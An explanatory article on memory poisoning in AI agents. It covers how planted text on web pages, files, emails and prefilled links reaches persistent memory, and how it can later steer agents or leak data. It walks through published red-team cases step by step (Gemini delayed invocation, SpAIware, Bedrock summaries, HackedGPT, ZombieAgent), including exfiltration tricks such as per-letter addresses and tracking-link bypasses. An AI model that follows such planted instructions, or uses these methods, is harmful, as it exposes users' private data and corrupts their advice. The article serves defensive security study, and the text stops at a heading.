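# Security threats to persistent memory in AI agents: poisoned web content, data theft and the limits of local storage

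## What is persistent memory in an AI agent, and why does it need protecting?

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent stores in one session and loads in later ones. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web browsing, email or file access, on a user's behalf. Memory lets it carry the user's preferences, projects and past decisions from one task to the next. It also creates a security problem, because an agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, and some of that text can be stored in memory and affect the agent's behaviour long afterwards. Getting an attacker's content into an agent's persistent memory is called memory poisoning. Security researchers have demonstrated it on deployed products, including ChatGPT and Gemini (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., *Trojan Hippo Bench*, 2026).

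### Where the memory sits

A language model receives text, returns more text, and keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells programmers to send the full conversation history with every request. Even a single chat therefore depends on the software around the model to supply the earlier messages. This software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory. The text the model receives at one moment is its context. For an agent to "remember" that its user is vegetarian, the harness has to save a sentence saying so and put it into the context of a later session.

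*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which is kept in a store the agent consults across sessions. Long-term memory can hold facts about the user, records of what the agent tried and how it went, and procedures, which are steps the agent loads and carries out when a similar task comes up. The paper rates procedures as the higher-impact target because they directly govern what the agent does, while facts only inform it.

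### Five designs

The simplest design is a list of facts that the harness loads in full every time. The model uses a tool to add an entry when the user says something like "remember this". ChatGPT's saved memories, launched in April 2024, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post on the history of the feature, they depended on strong cues like this and tended to go stale. A user can read the whole list and spot an odd entry.

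Retrieval by similarity scales better but is harder to inspect. The harness cuts old conversations into chunks and runs each through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. When a new message arrives, the harness converts it to a vector too and fetches the stored chunks whose vectors are closest. Das and colleagues built a test email assistant that used 512-character chunks and fetched the eight nearest for each user message.

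Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, uses a language model to decide what to store from a conversation. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases. In the first, a model receives the newest pair of messages, a running summary of the conversation and some recent messages (ten in the paper's tests), and extracts candidate facts. In the second, the system retrieves the stored memories most similar to each candidate (also ten in the tests), and the model chooses whether to add the fact, use it to update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or change nothing. The stored entry is a paraphrase, so if the assistant summarised a web page and the model extracted a fact from that summary, the entry may read just like one that came from the user.

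Coding agents mostly keep their memory in plain text files. Anthropic's Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and OpenAI's Codex loads AGENTS.md. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with files that the agent opens only if it acts on a pointer in the first file. Claude Code also writes notes for itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, it keeps an index, MEMORY.md, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, into the context at the start of every conversation. Separate topic files hold further notes, which the agent can open on demand. Users can read, edit or delete any of these files. The documentation also warns that the agent treats CLAUDE.md and its own notes as context and that nothing enforces them, so "never upload my files" in CLAUDE.md is a request that the agent may not follow. For blocking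 an action regardless of the model's output, Anthropic points users to a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point.

The last design has no separate store. The harness keeps the conversation history itself in the context and drops the oldest text when space runs out. Das and colleagues use this sliding window as their baseline.

Commercial products mix these designs and change quickly. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on past chats as well as its list of saved items, using a background process that condenses many conversations into a description of the user. A stronger version of that process followed in 2026, and OpenAI now labels the list "legacy" on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users of the newer system see a summary that may leave out some of the information the system can use.

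Which component writes the memory matters as much as the format. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which the main model saves a memory by calling a tool from systems in which an external manager, such as Mem0, monitors the conversation and selects what to save. The external manager may run after the reply has been sent. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) notes that memory writes usually happen at different times from the user's actions, so the common safeguard of asking a person to approve each step doesn't suit them well.

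### Write, retrieve, use

All five designs go through the same steps, and Pulipaka and colleagues put them into two equations. Let M be the memory store before a session begins. The user's input is U = (q, d), where q is the request and d is any material that comes with it, such as a web page or a document. W is the writing mechanism, which takes the input and the existing store and produces new memories. After the session the store is

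M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

where ∪ is the union of two sets: M' contains everything that was in M, plus whatever W produced. In a later session the user gives a new input, U'. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects memories from M' that suit this input, and G is the model generating its response. The result y, which may be an answer or an action, is

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a hotel's web page. The request is q and the page is d. If W stores a sentence from the page as one of the user's preferences, that sentence is now in M'. Two months later the user asks for help with a trip, R selects the sentence because it concerns hotels, and G produces a recommendation that fits it. The page d does not appear in the second equation, but it still affects y through M'. An attacker who controls only one web page can therefore influence the agent's behaviour in a session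 the attacker will never see.

The attack fails if W does not store the text, R does not select it, or G ignores it. If each step independently succeeded for the attacker 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A high success rate at one step therefore does not show how often the whole attack works.

The designs differ in where they filter entries. With a full list, R returns everything, so a planted entry reaches the context every time. With a vector store, R returns only some entries, so a planted one surfaces mainly when the user raises a related subject. With retained history, W keeps everything and R returns whatever still fits in the context. The first equation is a simplification for Mem0, which also rewrites and deletes entries, so a later true statement might displace a planted one, or the reverse.

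### What persistence adds to prompt injection

Memory poisoning from a web page or an email is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because, as Dash and colleagues explain, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the language model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, with no structural mark between instructions and data. The model has to infer from wording and position which parts are instructions.

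Das and colleagues describe the result as a confused deputy problem, an older computer security term for a case where someone tricks a program into misusing authority that they lack themselves. Here the deputy is the agent, which can read the user's inbox and send mail in the user's name. The attacker can do neither, but anybody can email the user, and the agent may treat the text of that email as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to break a password, and each action passes the ordinary permission checks because the agent has permission.

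Without memory, the damage from such an injection is generally limited to the session in which the agent read the text. Gadgil and colleagues explain the difference memory makes by comparison with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another person's browser as though a trusted website had supplied it. In the reflected form, the script typically travels in a link. When the victim clicks the link, the site echoes the script back in its response and the browser runs it once. In the stored form, the attacker leaves the script in something the site keeps, such as a comment, and the site serves it to every visitor until somebody removes it. Ordinary indirect prompt injection resembles the reflected form, while an instruction that reaches memory resembles the stored form because it can take effect whenever the harness loads that memory.

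So the attacker needs to write to memory only once and can then wait. By the time the memory takes effect, the page or email it came from has left the context, and the user has little reason to be suspicious. Microsoft adds that investigators will find the event harder to reconstruct. The model may also trust the text more once it is stored as a memory. Das and colleagues point out that harnesses commonly put memories into the system prompt, which models trust more than tool output, so a defence built to distrust web pages and emails no longer applies to the same words. Placement varies between products. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, but that position is also trusted, since it is where the user's own messages appear.

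The comparison with cross-site scripting fails in two ways. A browser runs the script it receives, whereas a model may not follow a planted instruction, so researchers report attack success rates (the share of trials in which the attacker achieved the goal). Web developers also have a reliable fix, which is to encode stored text so that the browser displays it instead of running it. Language models have no equivalent, and Das and colleagues call defence against prompt injection an unsolved problem.

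Security bodies now treat memory poisoning as its own category of threat. In December 2025 the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community that publishes guidance on AI security, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with more than 100 contributors by its own count (OWASP, 2025). The sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry says the problem is persistence, because the system keeps trusting and reusing the corrupted context. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has a parallel category, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers both stored memories and earlier messages in a conversation thread.

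### Two kinds of harm

Microsoft describes two roles for an agent's memory, and either can fail without the other. Memory steers what the agent does, so false or hostile content in it is a loss of integrity. It also holds private information, which an unauthorized person might read, causing a loss of confidentiality.

In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a planted memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink biases later shopping advice. This damages the memory's integrity but exposes no private data. A thief who copies the memory files from a stolen laptop damages only confidentiality, since every entry may be accurate. Both harms occur when a planted memory leads the agent to send private data to an attacker, which is called exfiltration. Exfiltration requires an outbound channel, which is any way for data to leave the agent's machine or service, such as an email, a web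 request or the address of an image.

An agent's memory can hold very private data. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Das and colleagues cite a finding that 49% of language-model users who report a mental health condition use the models for therapeutic support. Encrypting the store would help protect such data from theft, but it would not protect against a false entry that the harness wrote by its normal route, since that entry would be encrypted along with the rest.

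### Four setups

Many people first think of protecting such data by keeping it on their own devices. Local-first storage means keeping the main copy of the data on the user's device and treating any server copy as secondary. Network isolation means blocking all of an agent's network connections, or all except those on an approved list. People often use "local" for both, and also for running the model itself on the device. Comparing four combinations helps distinguish these choices.

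| Setup | Where the memory is | Where the model runs | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hosted | Provider's servers | Provider's servers | Through the provider's service |
| Local memory, hosted model | User's device | Provider's servers | Required for every model call |
| Local with web access | User's device | User's device | Open to web pages and online services |
| Local and offline | User's device | User's device | None |

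ChatGPT is fully hosted, meaning OpenAI keeps both the remembered information and the model on its own systems. Claude Code usually stores memory locally but uses a hosted model. It saves its automatic notes as files on one machine and does not share them across machines. However, the model runs elsewhere and retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send whatever memories it loads along with the request.

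In the other two setups, the user runs a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware, so no provider needs to see the context. One setup has web access, so the agent can still fetch pages that anyone may have written and send requests out. The offline setup is fully isolated from the network, but outside text can still reach the agent in any file the user copies onto the machine.

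## How does text on a web page become a lasting memory?

Text from a web page enters an agent's memory only when the model or another part of the harness copies something from the page. Products differ in what triggers the copying and what determines the wording. The model may call a memory tool during a conversation, or a summary or extraction step may run later, when the user is no longer looking. An attacker can also plant a memory without getting the assistant to read a page, by using a link that opens the assistant with a request to remember something already filled in.

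### The model calls its own memory tool

An attacker can hide text in a web page that tells the model to save a memory. If the model mistakes that text for the user's request, it calls its memory tool. A harness that checks with the user before saving gives them a chance to refuse. Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who publishes as Embrace The Red, reports in *Windsurf* that the coding agent of that name had no such check. It called its memory tool automatically, so an attacker could store false facts and lasting instructions.

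Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness. In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Embrace The Red's write-up of a 2026 talk, Rehberger shows a document that made Copilot store a language preference the user had never expressed. Copilot then answered English questions in Mandarin. A document could also make Copilot delete memories, which would help an attacker hide evidence of the attack. The visible sign that Copilot had saved a memory was a line in small type under the user's message. Microsoft reported both problems fixed in December 2025.

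Google had partly anticipated this kind of attack. Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing outside content. Rehberger got round this restriction by having Gemini read the content first and write to memory later, as he explains in his February 2025 Embrace The Red post, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

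The attack starts when the user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include an instruction in its summary to save certain facts if the user gives a particular everyday reply, such as "yes". The summary ends with a question that invites that reply. Gemini saves nothing until the user answers. It is then responding to the user's message instead of the document, so it calls the memory tool as though the user had asked it to. In the demonstration, Gemini stored a nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat, and it used the false entry when Rehberger asked about his age. An attentive user could have noticed the attack, because the instruction appeared in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the entry.

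Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, before he published the post, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted by Fudzilla, Google said this was because the attacker had to trick someone into summarising a malicious document, and because Gemini's memory had only a limited effect on a session. Google had earlier restricted how Gemini displayed links, which closed a known way of getting data out. According to Techzine, it took no further steps at that time against delayed invocation itself.

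Google made stronger changes after a second report. In February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed Google that calendar invitations and emails could use the same delay to control other tools, such as those that open a smart home's windows. Google then required the user's explicit confirmation for more actions and deployed content classifiers, which are models that look for malicious instructions in incoming material. When Or Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, tried the delayed trigger again, Gemini refused every time. He reports this result in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) and infers from outside testing that a new check compared the user's "yes" with Gemini's previous message to see whether the consent made sense.

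Yair defeated that check too. He got Gemini to ask for permission in a way that the check counted but the user did not understand or hear. This let him store a false name in Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar attacks had failed to do. The memory belongs to the account, so the entry would have been present on both the user's phone and laptop. A user's "yes" is weak evidence of consent when an attacker can shape the question. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improved classifiers stopped the attack, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. In April 2026 Google wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from.

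### The session summary carries the instruction over

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can save memories automatically. When a session ends or times out, the service sends the transcript to a language model with a prompt template for summarizing the user's goals and the assistant's actions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days, and the service adds them to the agent's instructions in later sessions.

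*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, follows one attack on this process from start to finish. The team built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, and ran it on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default templates. The attacker in the scenario had no access to the system, only a web page and a way to persuade a user to give the chatbot the page's address.

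The page appeared to be a guide to American national parks and their nearest airports, but it had instructions hidden beneath the visible text. The chatbot fetched the page and answered the user's question normally. Nothing looked wrong because the instructions were written to affect the later summary and were unrelated to the question.

When the session ended, the harness inserted the whole conversation, including the fetched page, into the summary template. The hidden text imitated the template's markup, so the model treated part of the page as instructions for writing the summary. The summary listed the user's real goals and the assistant's real actions, along with the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. Amazon's harness stores every topic in the summary, so it saved the attacker's instructions to memory. The default template also asks the model to include every detail of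 the conversation, which probably made the attack easier.

Several days later in the scenario, the user returned to book a flight to Glacier National Park, and the harness loaded the summary into the system instructions. The agent made the booking, but its plan now included steps from the planted text, so it also used its web-reading tool to send the booking details to the attacker's server. The user saw only an ordinary booking confirmation.

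This is one successful demonstration in a lightly protected setup, with Amazon's optional filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Unit 42 gives no success rate. Amazon's representatives replied that the filter's prompt-attack policy provides effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that it can stop this particular attack. Unit 42 attributes the weakness to prompt injection in general, not to a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform.

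### A separate extractor stores a "fact about the user"

When a separate extractor such as Mem0 writes the memory, the main model does not need to call a memory tool. A restriction like Gemini's, which blocks the memory tool while the model handles outside content, would therefore not prevent the write.

Suppose a hotel's web page says that the reader always books with this chain, and the assistant repeats the claim in its summary of the page. The extractor may then store the claim because it looks like a lasting fact about the user. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it because it doesn't contain any.

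Pulipaka and colleagues tested external memory managers and assistants that save their own memories. Outside content could make either kind store an invented fact about the user. A later section compares how often this happened.

### A link fills in the request

Most major assistants accept links that contain a ready-made prompt. Clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already in the input box, and sometimes the assistant runs it immediately. A website can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button and have the prompt ask the assistant both to summarize the page and to remember the site as a trusted source. The prompt reaches the model as the user's own message, so a defence that separates the user's words from outside content misclassifies it as the user's words.

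In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were already using this method for marketing. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. All were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Most of the prompts Microsoft published were designed to store a short endorsement, but the most aggressive were designed to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free code packages and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

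These numbers are for attempts, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later recommendations changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. Its most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking one of these buttons, is hypothetical. However, the count covers only links found in email, so it may well understate how common the buttons are on websites.

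A more serious flaw affected Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal. The security company Varonis found that a crafted link could run a prompt without the user's consent, according to *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The United Nations University (UNU) describes how a page that the user asked Copilot to summarise could also write an attacker's instructions into memory, where they survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025 and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026. The OECD entry lists the business version, 365 Copilot, as affected, but UNU says this particular attack did not affect it.

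### Four write channels and nine weaknesses

Most of these cases came to light one product at a time. Dash and colleagues looked for the cases' common structure and identified four write channels, which differ in what triggers a write to memory and what determines its content.

In the first channel, which Dash and colleagues call explicit instruction-executed, some text contains an instruction to save something, and the agent saves it as worded. Rehberger's attacks and the marketing links are examples. In the second, system prompt-driven, the developer gives the model a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant, and the model uses it to assess incoming content. An external extractor works similarly, although Dash and colleagues do not list it as a separate channel. In the third, compaction-driven, the harness condenses the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends,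 as in the Bedrock demonstration. In the fourth, experience-to-procedure, the agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable set of steps. If one of those steps came from an attacker's file, it becomes part of the procedure.

They identify nine weaknesses that expose these channels: two in the model, two in the developer's prompts and five in the design of the system.

| Level | Weakness | Channels affected |
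|---|---|---|
| Model | The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | The model loses track of which source a statement came from | System prompt, compaction |
| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | System prompt |
| Prompt | The summary prompt does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store | Explicit instruction, system prompt, compaction |
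| System | All sources share one context | Explicit instruction, system prompt, compaction |
| System | Outside text takes up space, so it can bring on a compaction | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new procedure before the agent saves it | Experience-to-procedure |
| System | Self-improvement reinforces a bad step | Experience-to-procedure |

Seven of the nine lie outside the model, so a better model alone would not remove them. The last one could be the most damaging, because an agent that refines its own procedures treats each run without an error as confirmation, and later steps may come to depend on the attacker's step. This is an inference from how such agents work, since Dash and colleagues tested one write and one later session and did not follow a procedure as it developed.

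### MPBench

Those tests use MPBench, a benchmark the team built with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case gives the agent an ordinary task, such as handling email, browsing the web or running a script, and outside content containing the attacker's text. After the session, a second language model checks whether any entry in the memory store carries the attacker's instruction, verbatim or paraphrased. The agent then gets a related question in a new session, and the second model judges whether the response reflects the planted entry.

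This produces two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) here covers the write alone: the share of all cases in which the attacker's instruction reached the store. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those successful writes that went on to influence the later session. The share of attacks that passed both stages is therefore

ASR × RSR

Dash and colleagues ran two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw does not build procedures from experience, so the last type of attack applied only to Hermes.

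| What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | Hermes ASR | Hermes RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Asks for a save once the user gives a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeats a claim so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| States a false fact, with no instruction | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
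| Gives an invented record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Adds a step to a new procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Since both agents ran the same model, the difference comes from their harnesses. Hermes saves more readily and condenses its memory once it reaches only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. Two agents are weak evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible.

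The delayed trigger that Rehberger used on Gemini also worked well here. OpenClaw stored the attacker's text in 68% of the cases that used this trigger, compared with 18% for a plain request to save it.

MPBench simplifies some of the conditions an attacker would face. For web browsing, email and Slack messages, the benchmark pasted the attacker's text into the prompt with a label marking it as external, and asked the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might get no such warning. The follow-up question is also always about the subject of the planted entry, so the second rate covers only cases where the user brings that subject up.

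### Why storage gives text authority

When an agent first reads a web page, the text arrives as a tool result, and its position in the context gives the model some reason to treat it as untrusted. Saving the text to memory usually removes that clue. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from, so memory can hold a sentence from a web page and a sentence from the user with nothing to distinguish them.

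The wording may also change when the agent saves the text. A page's claim about itself, "This hotel is the best choice," may become "The user prefers this hotel." A cautious model might discount the original claim, but a helpful agent ought to act on a user's preference, and the model usually has nothing to check the saved preference against. The entry may also appear later in the trusted system prompt, as the attacker's words did in the Bedrock demonstration.

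Filters mostly check incoming content rather than stored memories. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that inspect emails and files when a user asks Gemini about them, and reminders placed around that content to ignore any instructions in it. Both apply to material as it comes in. An entry recalled from memory weeks later is no longer an incoming email or file, so text that gets past the filter once does not have to get past it again unless the harness also scans its own memory store.

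The first inspection is also unreliable. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences against memory-poisoning attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard. It detected 68% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable patterns, such as a request to save something, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 62%. Another defence, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and flagged 53% of harmless inputs.

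Dash and colleagues argue that a defence has to examine the memory write itself. A false statement about a company's network policy looks like any other policy unless it is compared with what the agent may store and act on. Microsoft 365 Copilot now does part of this. Classifiers inspect content and remove malicious input before the system saves a memory. A second check, on explicit writes, compares the model's call to the memory tool with the user's intent. Microsoft has published no detection rate for either check. The intent check looks better suited to false facts than the classifiers do, because a plausible but invented preference contains little that a classifier could recognise as malicious.

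## How does a planted memory send private data to an attacker?

A planted memory can leak private data once the user shares it and the agent can send it out, for example by requesting a web address. When a program requests a page or an image, the website's server receives the whole address and commonly logs it, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If an agent writes a user's salary into the address of an image on an attacker's site, the attacker receives the salary when the agent requests the image, even if no such image exists.

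### One user, six steps

Hanna, a hypothetical user, has an assistant that runs on its provider's servers. It remembers things between sessions, opens web pages and displays images in its replies. In March she asks it to summarise an online guide to home insurance. Text hidden in the page makes the assistant store an instruction in its memory to copy whatever she writes about her health into the address of an image. In April she asks it to help her write to her employer about an illness.

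| Step | What Hanna sees | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant reads the hostile page | An accurate summary of the guide | The model does not follow the hidden text |
| 2. The harness stores the instruction | A small notice that memory has changed, or nothing | The harness asks Hanna before saving, or a check rejects the entry |
| 3. The session ends | A finished chat in her history | Hanna finds the entry in her memory settings and deletes it |
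| 4. In April, Hanna describes her illness | Her own message | She uses a temporary chat, which loads no memories |
| 5. The harness loads the instruction and the model follows it | Nothing | The harness does not retrieve the entry, or the model ignores it |
| 6. The app requests the image, and her message reaches the attacker's server | A good draft of her letter, and perhaps an image too small to notice | The app refuses to load images from unknown addresses |

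Hanna's best chance is the notice at step 2. Deleting the March chat would not help if her assistant worked as ChatGPT did in 2024. OpenAI's guidance at the time, quoted by The Hacker News, was that "deleting a chat doesn't erase its memories".

The provider can also stop the entry at step 2. Anthropic's instructions to Claude forbid storing commands word for word, such as a command to always fetch a certain site. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger reports that lasting instructions seem harder to plant in reasoning models such as Claude Opus 4.7. The model still saved false facts in five of his ten attempts, although each time it had either suspected an attack or questioned whether to save them.

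The gap between March and April matters because by April only the memory store connects Hanna to the page. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of delayed attacks, reproduces this gap with four sessions. The agent reads the instruction in the first session, does harmless work in the next two and encounters the trigger in the last. The harness wipes the conversation history between sessions. Otherwise the agent could reread the instruction there, and the test would measure ordinary prompt injection in a long chat.

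Hanna gets the letter she asked for, so she has no reason to investigate. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that cross sessions, illustrates the same problem with an agent that completes an expense summary but changes the recipient to a different company. Someone who checked only whether the agent had finished the task would miss the attack.

### SpAIware

Rehberger demonstrated the full attack on ChatGPT's macOS app and published it in September 2024 as SpAIware. The attack built on a data leak he had reported to OpenAI in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. ChatGPT could display images from any website, so an injected instruction could make it put private text into an image's address. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat in May 2023 by restricting which images the browser would load.

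OpenAI released a partial fix in December 2023. ChatGPT's web app began using an OpenAI service called url_safe to check that the address of an image or link was safe before displaying it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) found this a bit weird, since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites. The fix also required each app to run the check, and the iOS app did not, nor did the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024.

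ChatGPT's new memory made this gap more serious. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that outside content could plant false memories. In his demonstration, according to Futurism, an uploaded file convinced ChatGPT that he was more than 100 years old and lived in the Matrix. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security problem. So far, he had shown only that an attacker could make ChatGPT give wrong answers.

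In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two weaknesses, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user asks ChatGPT to look at a website, text on the site makes it save an instruction to its memory. ChatGPT loads that memory into every new conversation. From then on it adds an invisible image to its replies, with the conversation in the image's address, so the attacker's server receives both the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers. Rehberger says an attacker could in principle also use the connection to send ChatGPT new instructions.

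The text Rehberger had planted on the website stopped working in July, and he found a replacement. In September OpenAI fixed the leak with version 1.2024.247 of the app, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on the 20th.

The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images, but websites could still write to ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories and delete anything suspicious. An instruction planted before the update would presumably have stayed in memory, harmless until the attacker found another way to get data out.

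Vendors usually fix this kind of attack by blocking the channel through which the data leaves. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen products that had leaked data through prompt injection and writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually in this way. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's post on Microsoft Copilot that the outbound channel is the only part of the system where a vendor can realistically enforce a rule. Ordinary code can block a forbidden address every time, but a model that refuses one hostile instruction may follow another that is worded differently. If the memory write still works after the fix, an attacker can combine it with the next outbound channel somebody finds.

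### HackedGPT

OpenAI also put a barrier between web pages and users' memories. When ChatGPT opened a page, a separate, less capable model called SearchGPT read it without access to the user's memories or conversation, so hostile text on the page should not have been able to expose either. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes seven flaws and techniques that together defeated this barrier and several others.

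In Tenable's demonstrations, instructions in a blog's comment section made SearchGPT include further instructions in its summary of the blog. The summary became part of the conversation that ChatGPT read, and ChatGPT followed the instructions as if it had written them itself. A bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed code could hide the added text from the user. The same method could make ChatGPT save a memory, after which every reply in every conversation could leak private information.

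An attacker therefore no longer needed to lure anyone to a particular website, because a comment on a popular blog might be enough. In another demonstration, Tenable set up a site about an obscure subject and waited for OpenAI's search crawler to index it. When a user asked ChatGPT about that subject, SearchGPT found the site by itself and followed the instructions there.

To get the data out, Tenable had to get past the url_safe check, which accepted every address at bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com tracking links that redirect to the listed site, so any site in Bing's index had an address that passed the check. Nobody can add data to these links, so Tenable had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by loading the matching links in order. This is slow, but it works for short text such as a name or a password.

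OpenAI fixed some of the flaws with Tenable's help. Tenable did most of the research on GPT-4o, including the published memory demonstration, and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. Its separate notice on the memory flaw, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists it as unpatched. According to the notice's timeline, Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for an update six times, the last on 16 March 2025. The timeline ends there, so it is weak evidence about how ChatGPT behaves now.

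### ZombieAgent

When the security company Radware examined ChatGPT in September 2025, users could already link it to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and other services through connectors. These gave an attacker more data to steal and more places to leave instructions. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes three restrictions that OpenAI had put in place and how the attack got round each one.

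ChatGPT would open a web address only if it was unchanged, so telling it to add private data to an address no longer worked. Radware instead supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order, much as in Tenable's attack.

ChatGPT also could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector. This restriction was meant to keep text from an email out of the memory store. However, ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. A user's uploaded file could also cause ChatGPT to write to memory.

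ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory, so Radware put the addresses, with instructions for using them, in an email from the attacker. The planted memory contained a rule to read that email whenever the user sent a message. A second planted rule made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user shared, which left more data to leak in later sessions.

The user had to share the attacker's file with ChatGPT only once. After that, ChatGPT read its memory and leaked private data before answering each message. An entry that only points to an email is hard to judge from the memory list, because the harmful instructions are in the email. The attacker could presumably also change those instructions easily by sending a new email with the same subject.

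Radware showed that the same weaknesses could also spread an attack through an organisation. A hostile email could make ChatGPT send addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker, whose server would then email the same instructions to those people. Radware also used the weaknesses to alter a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and three days later submitted an improved version with a 100% success rate, though Radware does not give the number of trials. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms the date. Neither account explains which step OpenAI blocked, so an outsider cannot tell whether files can still write to memory.

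OpenAI has since described a stricter rule. ChatGPT may load a web address automatically only if OpenAI's own web crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. For any other address, ChatGPT must look for a different source or show a warning that the user has to approve. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls this a significant improvement. He adds that an attacker who already has a few dozen pages in the crawler's index could still spell out small amounts of data, and that the rule does not prevent prompt injection itself.

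### Microsoft's Copilots

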